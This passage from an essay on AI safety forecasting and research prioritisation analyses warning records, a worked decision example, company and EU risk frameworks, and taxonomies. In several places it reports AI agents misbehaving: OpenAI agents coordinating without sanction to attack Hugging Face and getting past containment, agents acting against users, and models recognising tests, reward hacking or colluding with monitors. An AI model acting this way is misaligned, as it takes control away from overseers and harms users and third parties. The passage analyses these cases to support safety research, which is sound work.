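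This kind of coverage is easy to achieve. A category called "loss of control" would have covered almost any incident in which agents did something forbidden, but it wouldn't have given OpenAI a reason to look for a message board. A stricter test would have people sort later incidents without knowing what the taxonomy's creators had in mind, and would also count the categories that remained empty. If two people often put the same incident in different categories, the taxonomy is too vague for its coverage to mean much.

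Forecasts of misuse have a similar weakness. In a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, researchers warned that criminals might use synthetic speech to impersonate people. The following year, a criminal used a cloned voice in the fraud that Aliman and colleagues later included in their collection. The report also included a scenario in which a cleaning robot recognises a finance minister and kills her with a bomb, but no similar attack is known to have happened. Anyone who remembers only the voice warning will overestimate how accurate the report was.

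### Hindsight, vague warnings and missing cases

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning that it happened. Evans suggests that emergent misalignment may occur because a generally bad assistant is easier for a model to imitate than one that is malicious only about Python code and kind about everything else. This explanation is plausible, and it can make the result seem like something researchers should have foreseen. But Evans also says that neural networks can learn very specific behaviours, so if the experiment had produced a model that misbehaved only when writing code, that would have seemed just as easy to explain.

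Vague warnings can look accurate in hindsight too. *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025), which came out in the same month as Hammond and colleagues' work, discusses systems that keep generating new things without a fixed goal. It argues that components can be well behaved individually and still produce misaligned behaviour when they interact. That claim fits what happened at OpenAI, but it would also fit a price war between shopping agents or a traffic jam of automated cars. It came with no date and no sign to look for, so it could hardly have been proved wrong. It may still be a useful reason to test components together, but it shouldn't count as a successful forecast.

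The record also leaves out many failures. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a report with 44 documented incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Companies may have noticed other incidents without publishing them, or missed them entirely. OpenAI traced the coordination among its agents to rare cases in training only after the breach gave it a reason to look. Each hidden incident could confirm an earlier warning or be a problem that nobody had foreseen.

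Successful prevention can make a good warning look like a false alarm. OpenAI says it has invested heavily in finding and fixing reward exploits. If one of those fixes prevented an accident, the table will not include it. False alarms also go unrecorded, because researchers rarely return to an old paper to report that the danger they described never appeared.

### What hit rate the record supports

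The cases in the table can't give a reliable rate of successful prediction, because they were chosen for being famous. People had foreseen three of the five problems that turned out to be real. Of the five dangers that people had warned about, three proved serious and two were overrated or changed form. Both rates are 60%, but a different choice of cases could have produced almost any figure. Even in a random sample, three successes out of five would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

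Researchers described reward exploitation, hidden instructions and harmful coordination between agents before each caused a known serious incident, usually more than a year ahead. They were much worse at predicting which combination of technique and system type would cause a problem, such as teamwork training affecting agents meant to work alone. They also failed to predict two effects of ordinary training methods, which only experiments revealed.

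To measure a hit rate properly, researchers would have to write down their conjectures in advance, each with a date, an observable result and a probability. For example, someone might give a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 a company will report that instructions saved in an assistant's memory caused it to leak private data. Forecasters can score this by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if a company reports such a leak by then and 0 if none does. The forecast would score 0.16 in the first case and 0.36 in the second, while a forecast of 50% would score 0.25 either way. Lower scores are better, and after a few dozen forecasts researchers could tell whether a group did better than guessing.

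## Deciding when to act on an unproven problem

Someone who foresees a safety problem a year or more ahead usually can't prove it yet, and the record of earlier warnings is too short to show how much to trust a new one. Developers and governments still have to choose whether to prepare for the problem, test it further or leave it alone, and any of these choices can be a serious mistake.

### The evidence dilemma

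Bengio and colleagues call the choice between acting too early and acting too late the "evidence dilemma". It arises because AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. In February 2026, they reported that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. A study that takes a year to plan, run and publish may therefore describe systems that few people still use. Pre-release tests were also becoming less reliable, because models more often distinguished tests from real use.

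In 2025, several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this dilemma for technology in general in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what to change. By the time its harms are obvious, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission in the early twentieth century that thought the most serious problem with the motor car was the dust it raised from untarred roads.

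The office assistant with memory and email shows the same pattern on a small scale. Before release, its developer can add one database field that records where each saved note came from. If the developer waits two years, customers may have millions of notes with no recorded source, and nobody will be able to tell which ones came from strangers.

Collingridge wanted people to prefer technologies and policies that remain easy to correct, and to look for mistakes early, rather than try to get better at forecasting. This is good advice for a saved note, but it doesn't help much with a harm that nobody can undo.

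### A worked decision

The choice is easier to analyse with numbers, even invented ones. Suppose a conjectured problem has a 5% probability of being real. If it is real and nobody prepares, it will cause a loss of 1,000, in arbitrary units. Preparing early costs 20 and prevents the whole loss. On average, preparing now is worth

0.05 × 1,000 − 20 = 30

The problem is probably not real, but preparing is still worthwhile because the possible loss is 50 times the cost.

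The developer could first run a test that costs 2, detects 80% of real problems and wrongly flags 10% of false ones. Out of 1,000 conjectures like this one, 50 would be real and 950 wouldn't. The test would flag 40 of the real ones and 95 of the false ones, so a positive result would raise the probability that the problem is real from 5% to 40 in 135, or about 30%. A negative result would lower it to 10 in 865, or about 1%.

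At 30%, preparing is clearly worthwhile. At 1%, it would prevent an average loss of about 12 for a cost of 20, so the developer should leave the problem alone. The value of testing first, and preparing only after a positive result, is

0.04 × 1,000 − 0.135 × 20 − 2 ≈ 35

Testing first is about 5 better than preparing at once. The developer usually avoids the cost of preparing, which saves about 17 on average, but loses 10 through real problems that the test misses and pays 2 for the test.

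But testing takes time, and if the delay means that preparation can prevent only 860 of the loss instead of 1,000, testing first is worth slightly less than 30 and the developer should prepare at once. The two options break even when the delay loses about 13% of the benefit. Preparing at once is also better, even if testing causes no delay, when the test detects less than about 69% of real problems. The detection rate could easily fall below that if the model recognises the test and behaves well.

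The best choice also depends on the initial probability.

| Probability that the problem is real | Value of preparing now | Value of testing first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −19 | −3 | Neither |
| 1% | −10 | 4 | Test first |
| 5% | 30 | 35 | Test first |
| 10% | 80 | 75 | Prepare now |
| 20% | 180 | 153 | Prepare now |

Testing first is the best choice if the probability is anywhere between about 0.5% and 7.5%, so the developer only needs to know that it falls within that range. Even that may be hard to know. The invented estimate for the planted instruction in the office assistant ran from 0.01% to 10%, a range in which each of the three choices is sometimes best. For catastrophic risks, Jackson and colleagues note that experts dispute the structure of the scenarios as well as the numbers. A calculation can't settle a decision when its inputs are this uncertain, but it can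 show which number is most worth finding out.

The developer can also prepare in stages. Suppose that spending 5 of the 20 immediately is enough to avoid any loss from delay, and that the developer spends the other 15 only after a positive test. Preparing in stages is then worth about 31, slightly more than preparing fully at once. Recording the origin of each note is a first step of this kind, because it keeps later safeguards possible while someone tests whether the assistant needs them.

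The calculation also assumes that one party bears the whole loss. The developer pays for preparation, while customers and strangers may suffer most of the harm. A developer who counted only 300 of the 1,000 would still run the test but wouldn't prepare without one, and a developer who counted only 100 would neither test nor prepare. A government that counts everyone's losses can therefore disagree with a company about whether to act, even when both accept the same probability.

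Some people would also reject the whole method for the worst harms. Jackson and colleagues describe a tradition, drawn partly from the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, that treats certain risks as intolerable and prohibits them instead of managing them. People who hold this view won't accept a small chance of catastrophe, even if the average outcome looks favourable.

### How much evidence policy needs

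In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue that governments should base AI policy on credible evidence, including evidence of how much risk AI adds to what people can already do. They also want policy to produce missing evidence rather than just wait for it. They recommend encouraging tests before release, making companies disclose more about their safety practices, protecting outside researchers who look for faults, and monitoring harm after release.

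Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high standard of evidence favours inaction and leads governments to neglect the risks that are hardest to document. Companies choose which of their findings to disclose, and researchers can measure some harms much more easily than others. Harms with a precedent are also easier to establish than new ones, so the risks of an untried combination of techniques are especially hard to document. Casper and colleagues add that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries used demands for more evidence to delay regulation.

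Casper and colleagues also start by seeking evidence. They list 15 regulatory goals, including model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, so the two groups could support many of the same laws. They disagree more about what to do while that evidence is being gathered. In the worked example, both would pay for a better test, but Casper and colleagues would worry more that the company holding the necessary information would not want it run.

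In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) doubt that anyone can meaningfully estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. They favour resilience, which means improving society's ability to limit and recover from damage of any kind. General measures can be very good value. A preparation that costs 20 and removes a 5% chance of losing 1,000 has an expected net benefit of 30. If the same preparation worked against five such problems, its expected net benefit would be 230.

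Resilience still requires time and some foresight, because people have to decide what to protect and which failures to rehearse. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy slowly, as earlier technologies did, which would give institutions time to adapt. That may be true of most uses of AI, but OpenAI had only about six weeks' specific warning before the Hugging Face breach. Better containment would have helped regardless of what the company had predicted about agents working together, but institutions that take decades to adapt would have been too slow.

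Proponents of all three positions contributed to the work of Bengio and colleagues. Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor were in the writing group, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. The work makes no specific policy recommendations.

### The costs of publicity

Publishing a conjecture is a way of acting on it, and one risk is false alarms. Of the 135 positive results in the worked example, 95 would be wrong. Testing would still be worthwhile, but researchers who announced every positive result as a newly discovered danger would be wrong 70% of the time, and people might reasonably stop listening before they heard about one of the 40 correct results.

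Publication can also help attackers, because a good account of the planted instruction shows them how to plant one. Security researchers often tell the company privately first and publish later, commonly after 90 days. This works best when one company can fix the fault. A weakness in a whole combination may affect dozens of companies and have no complete fix, so a private warning would either reach too few people or soon become public. Researchers can still publish the mechanism and the remedy while withholding a working attack.

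A newer worry is that language models learn from what people write about them. To test this, Nathan Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on synthetic documents that discussed Claude's supposed tendency to exploit rewards but didn't demonstrate it (*Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, 2025). The models exploited rewards more or less often depending on what the documents claimed. Later training of the kind companies normally use removed the most severe behaviour.

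In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch with varying amounts of text about AI behavior. Adding documents about misbehaving AI made the models misbehave more, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Further training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

These results are a reason to control what goes into training data, but only a weak reason for researchers to withhold warnings. Both teams used large amounts of material written for the purpose, whereas a single paper is a tiny part of a model's training data. Developers can also filter out such papers or add accounts of good behaviour, so researchers can still publish their warnings. Developers should test the effects of these changes, because well-meant documents can backfire, as Jose and Stastny's did.

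### OpenAI's five criteria

Companies can reduce the pressure to improvise by adopting frameworks that set out in advance which evidence will lead to which action. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. A framework's rules for adding a new risk matter a great deal for conjectured problems, because a company may never test for a risk that isn't in its framework.

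OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit rules. If a risk meets five criteria, OpenAI measures it before each major release and prepares safeguards against it. The last column below roughly applies these criteria to unsanctioned coordination between agents, as it appeared in early 2025.

| Criterion | OpenAI's wording | Unsanctioned coordination in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
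| Plausible | "possible to identify a causal pathway for a severe harm" | Met in outline, by Hammond and colleagues' warning |
| Measurable | Tests must "closely track the potential for the severe harm" | Probably not met, since developers mostly tested systems alone |
| Severe | "a plausible threat model" that would create severe harm | Arguable, for example through attacks on power or water systems |
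| Net new | "cannot currently be realized as described" without frontier AI | Probably met |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harms "immediately felt", or inevitable for lack of a remedy | Depends on the target |

Severe harm here means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The criteria would exclude the planted instruction, however good the evidence for it, unless the same fault could cause enormous losses at many companies at once. Ordinary product testing has to deal with the smaller cases. The last criterion also excludes most harms that build up gradually, such as people losing a skill because they rely on AI.

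A risk that doesn't meet all five criteria can become a Research Category, which OpenAI studies until it can define and measure the danger better. One such category, "Undermining Safeguards", includes "colluding with oversight models". Another covers models that carry out long sequences of actions without human direction. OpenAI had categories covering parts of the coordination problem more than a year before the Hugging Face incident, but they didn't prevent it.

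Requiring a test before full admission is understandable, since a company can't enforce a threshold it can't measure. But for a new combination, the requirement can delay safeguards until researchers have solved the hardest part of the problem. OpenAI accepts in a footnote that safeguards may be necessary against "harms that have never been realized", so the requirement can be met by measuring a capability before any harm has occurred.

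In the first version of the framework, from December 2023, OpenAI planned a continuing search for unknown categories of catastrophic risk. Under the 2025 version, it instead reviews its main categories "periodically or when we learn significant new information".

### Persuasion under two sets of rules

Persuasion shows how much the decision to act depends on the criteria. OpenAI tracked it in 2023, but *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved it outside the framework, to be handled through product rules and misuse investigations. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found the reasons unconvincing. He pointed out that the old threshold for the highest level described content "strong enough to convince almost anyone" to act against their usual beliefs or interests, and argued that wider social remedies didn't relieve OpenAI of its responsibility.

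A year later, the risk reappeared under the name "harmful manipulation" in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists it alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and still expects monitoring after release to work better than tests beforehand. The framework also uses a much lower threshold for severe harm, which includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

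When OpenAI launched the newer framework, it said the older *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI can therefore count manipulation as a systemic risk under one framework and omit it from the main categories of the other.

### The European procedure

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, completed in July 2025, requires providers to consider four specified risks, including harmful manipulation, and to search for others. Providers start from broad kinds of harm, such as harm to public health, public security or fundamental rights, and use research, past incidents and information from the EU's AI Office to list the risks their model could pose. They then consider factors such as how fast each harm could spread and whether it is reversible, and write scenarios for the risks they judge to be systemic.

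CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers must assess risks at major decisions, such as a release or a significant update. They estimate the likelihood and severity of each risk and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, they add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

This search can include a conjectured problem before anyone has a reliable test for it, so it is more open than OpenAI's five criteria. The burden of proof also differs. In the code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories accept that they will often need state-of-the-art methods "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out" with simpler methods.

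The chapter applies to providers of models, not to AI systems as such, which seriously limits its use for new combinations. A small firm might connect another company's model to email and memory in a way the model's provider never considered. Under the code, providers should still account for software that others could foreseeably build around their models. This easily covers an office assistant, but a provider can't foresee every system its customers will build.

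Some critics thought the procedure admitted too many risks. In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the code's first draft, Hugging Face warned that focusing on the code's chosen categories could divert resources from risks with better evidence. It also objected to treating the risks in those categories at the level of the model, without regard to context. The second objection is stronger for this topic because context often makes a combination dangerous.

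### Capability thresholds and periodic arguments

In the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, Google DeepMind starts with ways a model could cause severe harm, then works out the minimum capability the model would need to do so. That version added a threshold for harmful manipulation and addressed models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct them or shut them down.

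Thresholds of this kind work well for dangers that grow with ability, such as help with weapons, but less well for some combinations. The Hugging Face incident, for example, depended on the agents' habit of teamwork as well as their hacking ability. A model can acquire a dangerous habit without crossing any capability threshold, and crossing one doesn't mean it has acquired such a habit.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company describes as voluntary, relies on regular Risk Reports and provides for external review of them in the version effective from 8 July. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) explicitly addresses dangers nobody has found, arguing that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" in the models it covers. It supports this claim with experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, an examination of the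 covered models' own training, and direct tests.

Several moderate reasons can together justify a strong conclusion, but only if they don't share a weakness. For example, a model that recognised evaluations could undermine both the direct tests and the reassuring experience with its predecessors. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations, along with the chance that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". It also argues separately that its threat modelling is sufficient. Outsiders can dispute each of these claims, but they would have much less to examine if they were told only that the model had passed a threshold test.

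### Acting when a danger can't be excluded

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. At this level, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, even though the assessment was preliminary. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that further tests had convinced the company that the model met the threshold.

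OpenAI had described this approach in its May framework, where it says it has treated thresholds as crossed "even in the absence of direct evidence" when it couldn't rule out that they had been. It also treats a test result as a minimum estimate of a model's abilities, because better scaffolding may later reveal abilities that the test missed. This rule is sensible for combinations, since new scaffolding often creates them.

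*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes two costly precautions at OpenAI: a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release, and monitoring, which OpenAI estimates adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. If the monitoring raises a critical alert and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity, even though many such alerts may be false. OpenAI also cited the Hugging Face incident as a reason for these measures, so they weren't purely a response to an unproven danger.

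In the same announcement, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, goes further and argues that "structured safety documentation should be required" before a company continues any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer would have to justify continuing, instead of critics having to prove a danger first. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make these arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), models needed a safety review before moving from research to internal use and again before release.

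Anthropic has since delayed its next generation of models on even less evidence of a specific danger. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company moved pre-training from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its security and its alignment standards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the decision precautionary and said no incident or well-founded concern had prompted it. The company also moved dozens of employees from model development to security, monitoring and safeguards, and may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with their progress by January.

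## Using taxonomies to set research priorities

A developer usually considers the dangers of one product, but people who fund research have to choose among hundreds of possible dangers, most of which nobody has examined. A taxonomy can help by putting very different dangers into one grid, where funders can compare them. But the resulting ranking depends heavily on how they define the categories and score the cells.

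### From categories to a ranking

A funder first defines the categories, counts the existing papers in each cell, and compares each count with the number that chance would predict. The funder then scores the cells with fewer papers than expected on four criteria: how likely companies are to deploy the combination, how severe the harm could be, how much progress researchers could make with the money available, and how well the expected lead time suits the research. The lead-time score is highest when research that starts now would finish shortly before people need it. It is low if the harm is decades away or will arrive before anyone can finish a study.

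Here are four invented cells, with scores from 1 to 5 that the funder multiplies together.

| Thin cell | Deployment | Severity | Tractability | Lead time | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants with memory: planted instructions | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 160 |
| Groups of agents: unsanctioned coordination | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 144 |
| Household robots run by language models: side effects | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 120 |
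| Medical software distilled from a general model: inherited traits | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 108 |

On these scores, the funder would pay for work on planted instructions first. But the deployment score for household robots is a guess about a young market. If a second expert gives it a 3 instead of a 2, the product rises to 180 and robots move from third place to first.

Splitting a category can change the ranking even if the underlying judgments stay the same. Suppose half of all groups of agents belong to a single company and half combine agents from different companies. The single-company groups score 5 for deployment and 4 for tractability, and the mixed groups score 3 and 2, so the original scores of 4 and 3 were averages. Severity and lead time are the same for both. Single-company groups now score 5 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 240 and rank first, while mixed groups score 3 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 72 and rank last.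 The groups companies are most likely to deploy are also the easiest to study, which the averaged scores did not show.

Splitting a cell also makes the literature look thinner. If a cell with 12 papers becomes two cells with six each, a funder who treats any cell with fewer than ten papers as a gap will see two gaps instead of none.

Multiplying scores also assumes that a 4 is twice as bad as a 2, but severity scales seldom work that way. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale in which "substantial" harm means a financial loss of $1 million to $100 million, and the next level, "severe", means $100 million to $10 billion. One step up can mean 100 times the damage. If the invented severity scores worked like this, unsanctioned coordination would rank first and planted instructions would drop to last.

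A funder can at least move each doubtful score by a point, recalculate the ranking, and prefer cells that stay near the top. If none do, the funder might first pay someone to find out how many household robots companies plan to sell.

### Why an empty cell is not yet a priority

A cell in a taxonomy can be empty for several ordinary reasons. The problem may be impossible. For example, a thermostat with one fixed rule has no reward to exploit. The problem may be harmless, like invented facts in a program that suggests names for pets. Or it may be too hard to solve with the available funding.

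An apparent gap in a taxonomy may be a problem that researchers have covered under another name. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh place a well-known paper on training language models with human feedback under "lack of control enforcement", and a method for making a model forget data under "system misspecification". Delaney and Guest have separate categories for human feedback and unlearning. Anyone who compared only the headings of the two taxonomies would see gaps that don't exist. Delaney and Guest also warn that companies may leave safety work unpublished because publishing could help competitors or because writing a paper takes time.

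Researchers in medicine and international development use a more careful version of this practice, called an evidence gap map. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which funds and reviews research on development programmes, helped to establish the method. The rows list interventions, such as cash grants or school meals, and the columns list outcomes, such as income or attendance. The mapmakers decide in advance which studies qualify, search for them systematically and assess the quality of the reviews they find. They also distinguish cells with no studies, where new experiments would help, from cells with many studies that nobody has reviewed together, where someone should start by reading what exists. Searching for reviews first would also have exposed the false gap in safe exploration on the 2020 map.

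Not every gap in medical knowledge is a research priority. In Britain, the James Lind Alliance collects questions about a disease from patients, carers and clinicians, checks whether existing research already answers them, and then brings these groups together to agree on the top ten research priorities. People who live with a disease may care most about a symptom that few researchers study. Users of AI systems could similarly help set priorities, for example by reporting which mistakes they no longer catch.

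Funders can also misjudge deployment if they estimate it from the number of papers. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warned that widespread use matters more for safety than research popularity. A robot that exists in three laboratories may be the subject of hundreds of papers, far more than a scheduling program used in thousands of hospitals. Sales figures, product announcements and usage data are better evidence for the deployment score.

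### Recent maps of the field

The MIT AI Risk Repository collects risks that researchers extract from other people's taxonomies. Its *Repository Update* (2025) describes version 4, from December 2025, which contains over 1,700 risks in seven domains and 24 subdomains. Version 1, from August 2024, had about 770 risks from 43 frameworks. The number of frameworks has since risen to 74.

The repository is most useful for finding missing categories. When the first version appeared, MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, CSAIL, reported that even the most thorough framework omitted about 30% of the risks found across all the frameworks. A grid built from a single taxonomy will therefore probably omit some risks.

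The MIT AI Risk Repository's categories have changed much less than its contents. Its *Repository Updates* (2024) listed 23 subdomains in December 2024. Over the next year, the researchers added about 800 risks but only one subdomain. The categories may be well chosen, or they may be so broad that almost any risk fits. The repository also records which risks people have named but not how much research exists on each, so it can't show which areas are under-researched.

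Delaney and Guest counted research directly, examining 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these papers, 39% were on improving human feedback and 24% were on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to translate a network's internal workings into concepts people understand. Only one paper was mainly about model organisms, and none was mainly about multi-agent safety or about controlling AI systems that may be misaligned. Each paper makes up more than 1% of the total, so categories with one, two or three papers are practically tied.

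Delaney and Guest then asked whether companies would fill the gaps anyway. Companies might do so to protect their reputations, comply with regulations or make their products more useful. Delaney and Guest expected these incentives to remain weak for model organisms, multi-agent safety and "safety by design", which includes systems with formal proofs of how they will behave. They thought all three might progress slowly without outside money or effort. This question usefully supplements the four scores, because a grant achieves little if a company would soon have done the same work without it.

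Their warning about multi-agent safety, published 22 months before OpenAI's agents organised the attack on Hugging Face, looks justified two years later. Their forecast for model organisms looks less accurate, since Anthropic's researchers have published such work themselves, including the study of models that learned to exploit programming tests.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found a different distribution in the 383 papers they reviewed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrong labels or corrupted inputs, and the next largest with a lack of monitoring. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, including whether an agent would accept correction and what it might do if it could modify its own code. But they mostly excluded preprints and left out online forums, where many safety researchers present their work first. Undesirable behaviour may therefore be a small topic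 only in journals and conference proceedings. A funder who used just one of these two maps would misjudge which topics researchers neglect.

### Safeguards that fail together

Even a well-studied problem may deserve more research if all the proposed solutions have the same weakness. Developers often rely on defence in depth, using several safeguards so that one can work when another fails. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that ten safeguards, each with a 10% chance of failing, would all fail once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but in 10% of cases if they always failed together.

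Partial overlap is also serious. Suppose each safeguard fails in 10% of cases, and half of these failures come from a cause that disables every safeguard. Two safeguards will then fail together in slightly more than 5% of cases, and adding eight more can't bring the figure below 5%.

Dung and Mai compared seven techniques with seven conditions in which a technique might fail:

- safety costs more than developers are willing to pay;
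- AI abilities become extreme or improve in sudden jumps;
- models learn early in training to pretend that they share people's goals;
- AI systems collude;
- something triggers emergent misalignment;
- checking an answer is not much easier than producing it;
- good behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

The table shows how many of these conditions they marked as a weakness of each technique.

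| Technique | How it works | Weaknesses | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate outputs, and training favours the ones they prefer | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback | A model rates outputs using written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two models argue, and a person picks the winner | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Engineers alter internal activity linked to a concept such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
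| Scientist AI | A proposed system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1 | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides tasks among weaker AI systems, and a new model learns from the result | 2 | 0 |

The three techniques that are easiest to add to current models (human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation) share five weaknesses, so using all three would give much less protection than three techniques with independent weaknesses. Six of the seven techniques depend on good behaviour carrying over safely from training, so Dung and Mai consider how training generalises one of the most pressing research topics. They also suggest public funding for Scientist AI, because companies are unlikely to pay for an approach that could leave them behind their competitors.

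They also recommend combining debate with representation engineering, because together the two techniques cover every condition except the last. But for each of the other six conditions, they clearly mark only one of the two techniques as safe. If that technique failed for some other reason, there would be no second safeguard, so the combination fills gaps without providing much defence in depth.

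Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and some entries are debatable. For example, their table lists neither deception nor collusion as a weakness of iterated amplification, but they write that it may be prone to both. If both were counted, it would have four weaknesses instead of two and look much closer to human feedback. Experiments could replace some of these judgements. A researcher could take a model that pretends to share people's goals, apply two safeguards separately, and count how often both miss the same case.

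### Priorities set by experts

Research priorities can also be set by asking specialists what matters most instead of counting papers. For *The Singapore Consensus*, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) combined existing research agendas into a draft and revised it with comments from more than 100 participants from 11 countries, who met in April 2025. The paper divides technical safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after deployment. Its topics include better measurement, risks from interactions between AI systems, and foresight methods such as scenario analysis, which other industries use much more than AI developers do.

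Song and colleagues identified research that rivals might want to share, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety, but they didn't rank these topics. Rivals' willingness to share research is a practical reason to choose a project, but it has little to do with how severe the problem is. A document written for broad agreement is also unlikely to feature a danger that few people have noticed.

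*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) ranks research areas by importance and tractability. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas, and 53 took part, each rating only the areas they knew. For importance, researchers rated how strongly they agreed that solving an area's problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. For tractability, they rated how strongly they agreed that spending $10 million on the area over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues then multiplied the two average ratings, a method similar to the invented example but without the scores for deployment and lead time.

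Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow had the highest product, 21.25. Only three people rated its importance, and all gave it a 5. If one had given it a 3, the product would have been about 18.4 and the area would have ranked sixth. The fourth-ranked area, monitoring agents built on language models, had nine ratings on each question, so its position is somewhat more reliable. O'Brien and colleagues omitted 29 areas because too few people had rated them, and those may well include some of the most neglected.

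The survey supports part of Delaney and Guest's map. The two categories in which they found no company papers, multi-agent safety and control of untrusted systems, are both among O'Brien and colleagues' 15 most promising areas. The same institute published both works, but the ratings came from researchers whom O'Brien and colleagues invited largely because of their publications. These researchers may have favoured their own specialities, and nobody can check whether they did because the survey was anonymous.

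The question's $10 million budget also affected the result. Controlling access to models scored 4.75 for importance but 2.75 for tractability, which kept it out of the top 15. Preventing models from copying themselves to outside computers scored 4.00 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. A government with $500 million to spend should not dismiss such areas just because $10 million would achieve little, especially after agents got past OpenAI's containment in July 2026.

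In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts about harms instead of research. The experts rated the severity of risks in the repository's 24 subdomains over three rounds, seeing each other's reasons and revising their answers. The five with the highest averages were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, centralisation of power, and false information. Their averages ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale, so their order is almost meaningless.

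The wording of the question mattered more. When Saeri and colleagues asked the experts to choose the three risks that worried them most, overreliance and unsafe use ranked eighth, though it ranked twentieth by severity. The experts had rated severity only for risks within their expertise, whereas everyone could choose their top three from the whole list.

A severe risk also isn't necessarily a good topic for technical research. Competitive pressure between developers tied for the highest severity, but Song and colleagues and O'Brien and colleagues couldn't have prioritized it because both excluded policy research. Saeri and colleagues' experts thought that practical, cost-effective measures could reduce the chance of competition causing a catastrophe from 17% to 7%, while the chance for environmental harm would remain at 12%. Such differences might suggest where action would help most, but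 Saeri and colleagues caution that a larger risk can fall by more because it starts higher.

### Problems that cross categories

Some problems belong to two categories, and people who build taxonomies often have to choose one. Delaney and Guest put each paper in the category that fit it best. The repository's researchers did the same with each risk, although Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Both categories were among the five most severe, so merging them would have made room for another risk in the top five.

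A taxonomy can also include a category that experts have no clear way to score. The repository includes the welfare of AI systems, but none of the ten kinds of harm on Saeri and colleagues' severity scale covered harm to an AI system. Several experts said their ratings reflected confusion about the question. A funder who saw only a low rating might mistake that confusion for a judgement that the risk is small.

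Divisions between research communities may hide more problems than the categories themselves do. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one group and 5% of the papers provided more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics.

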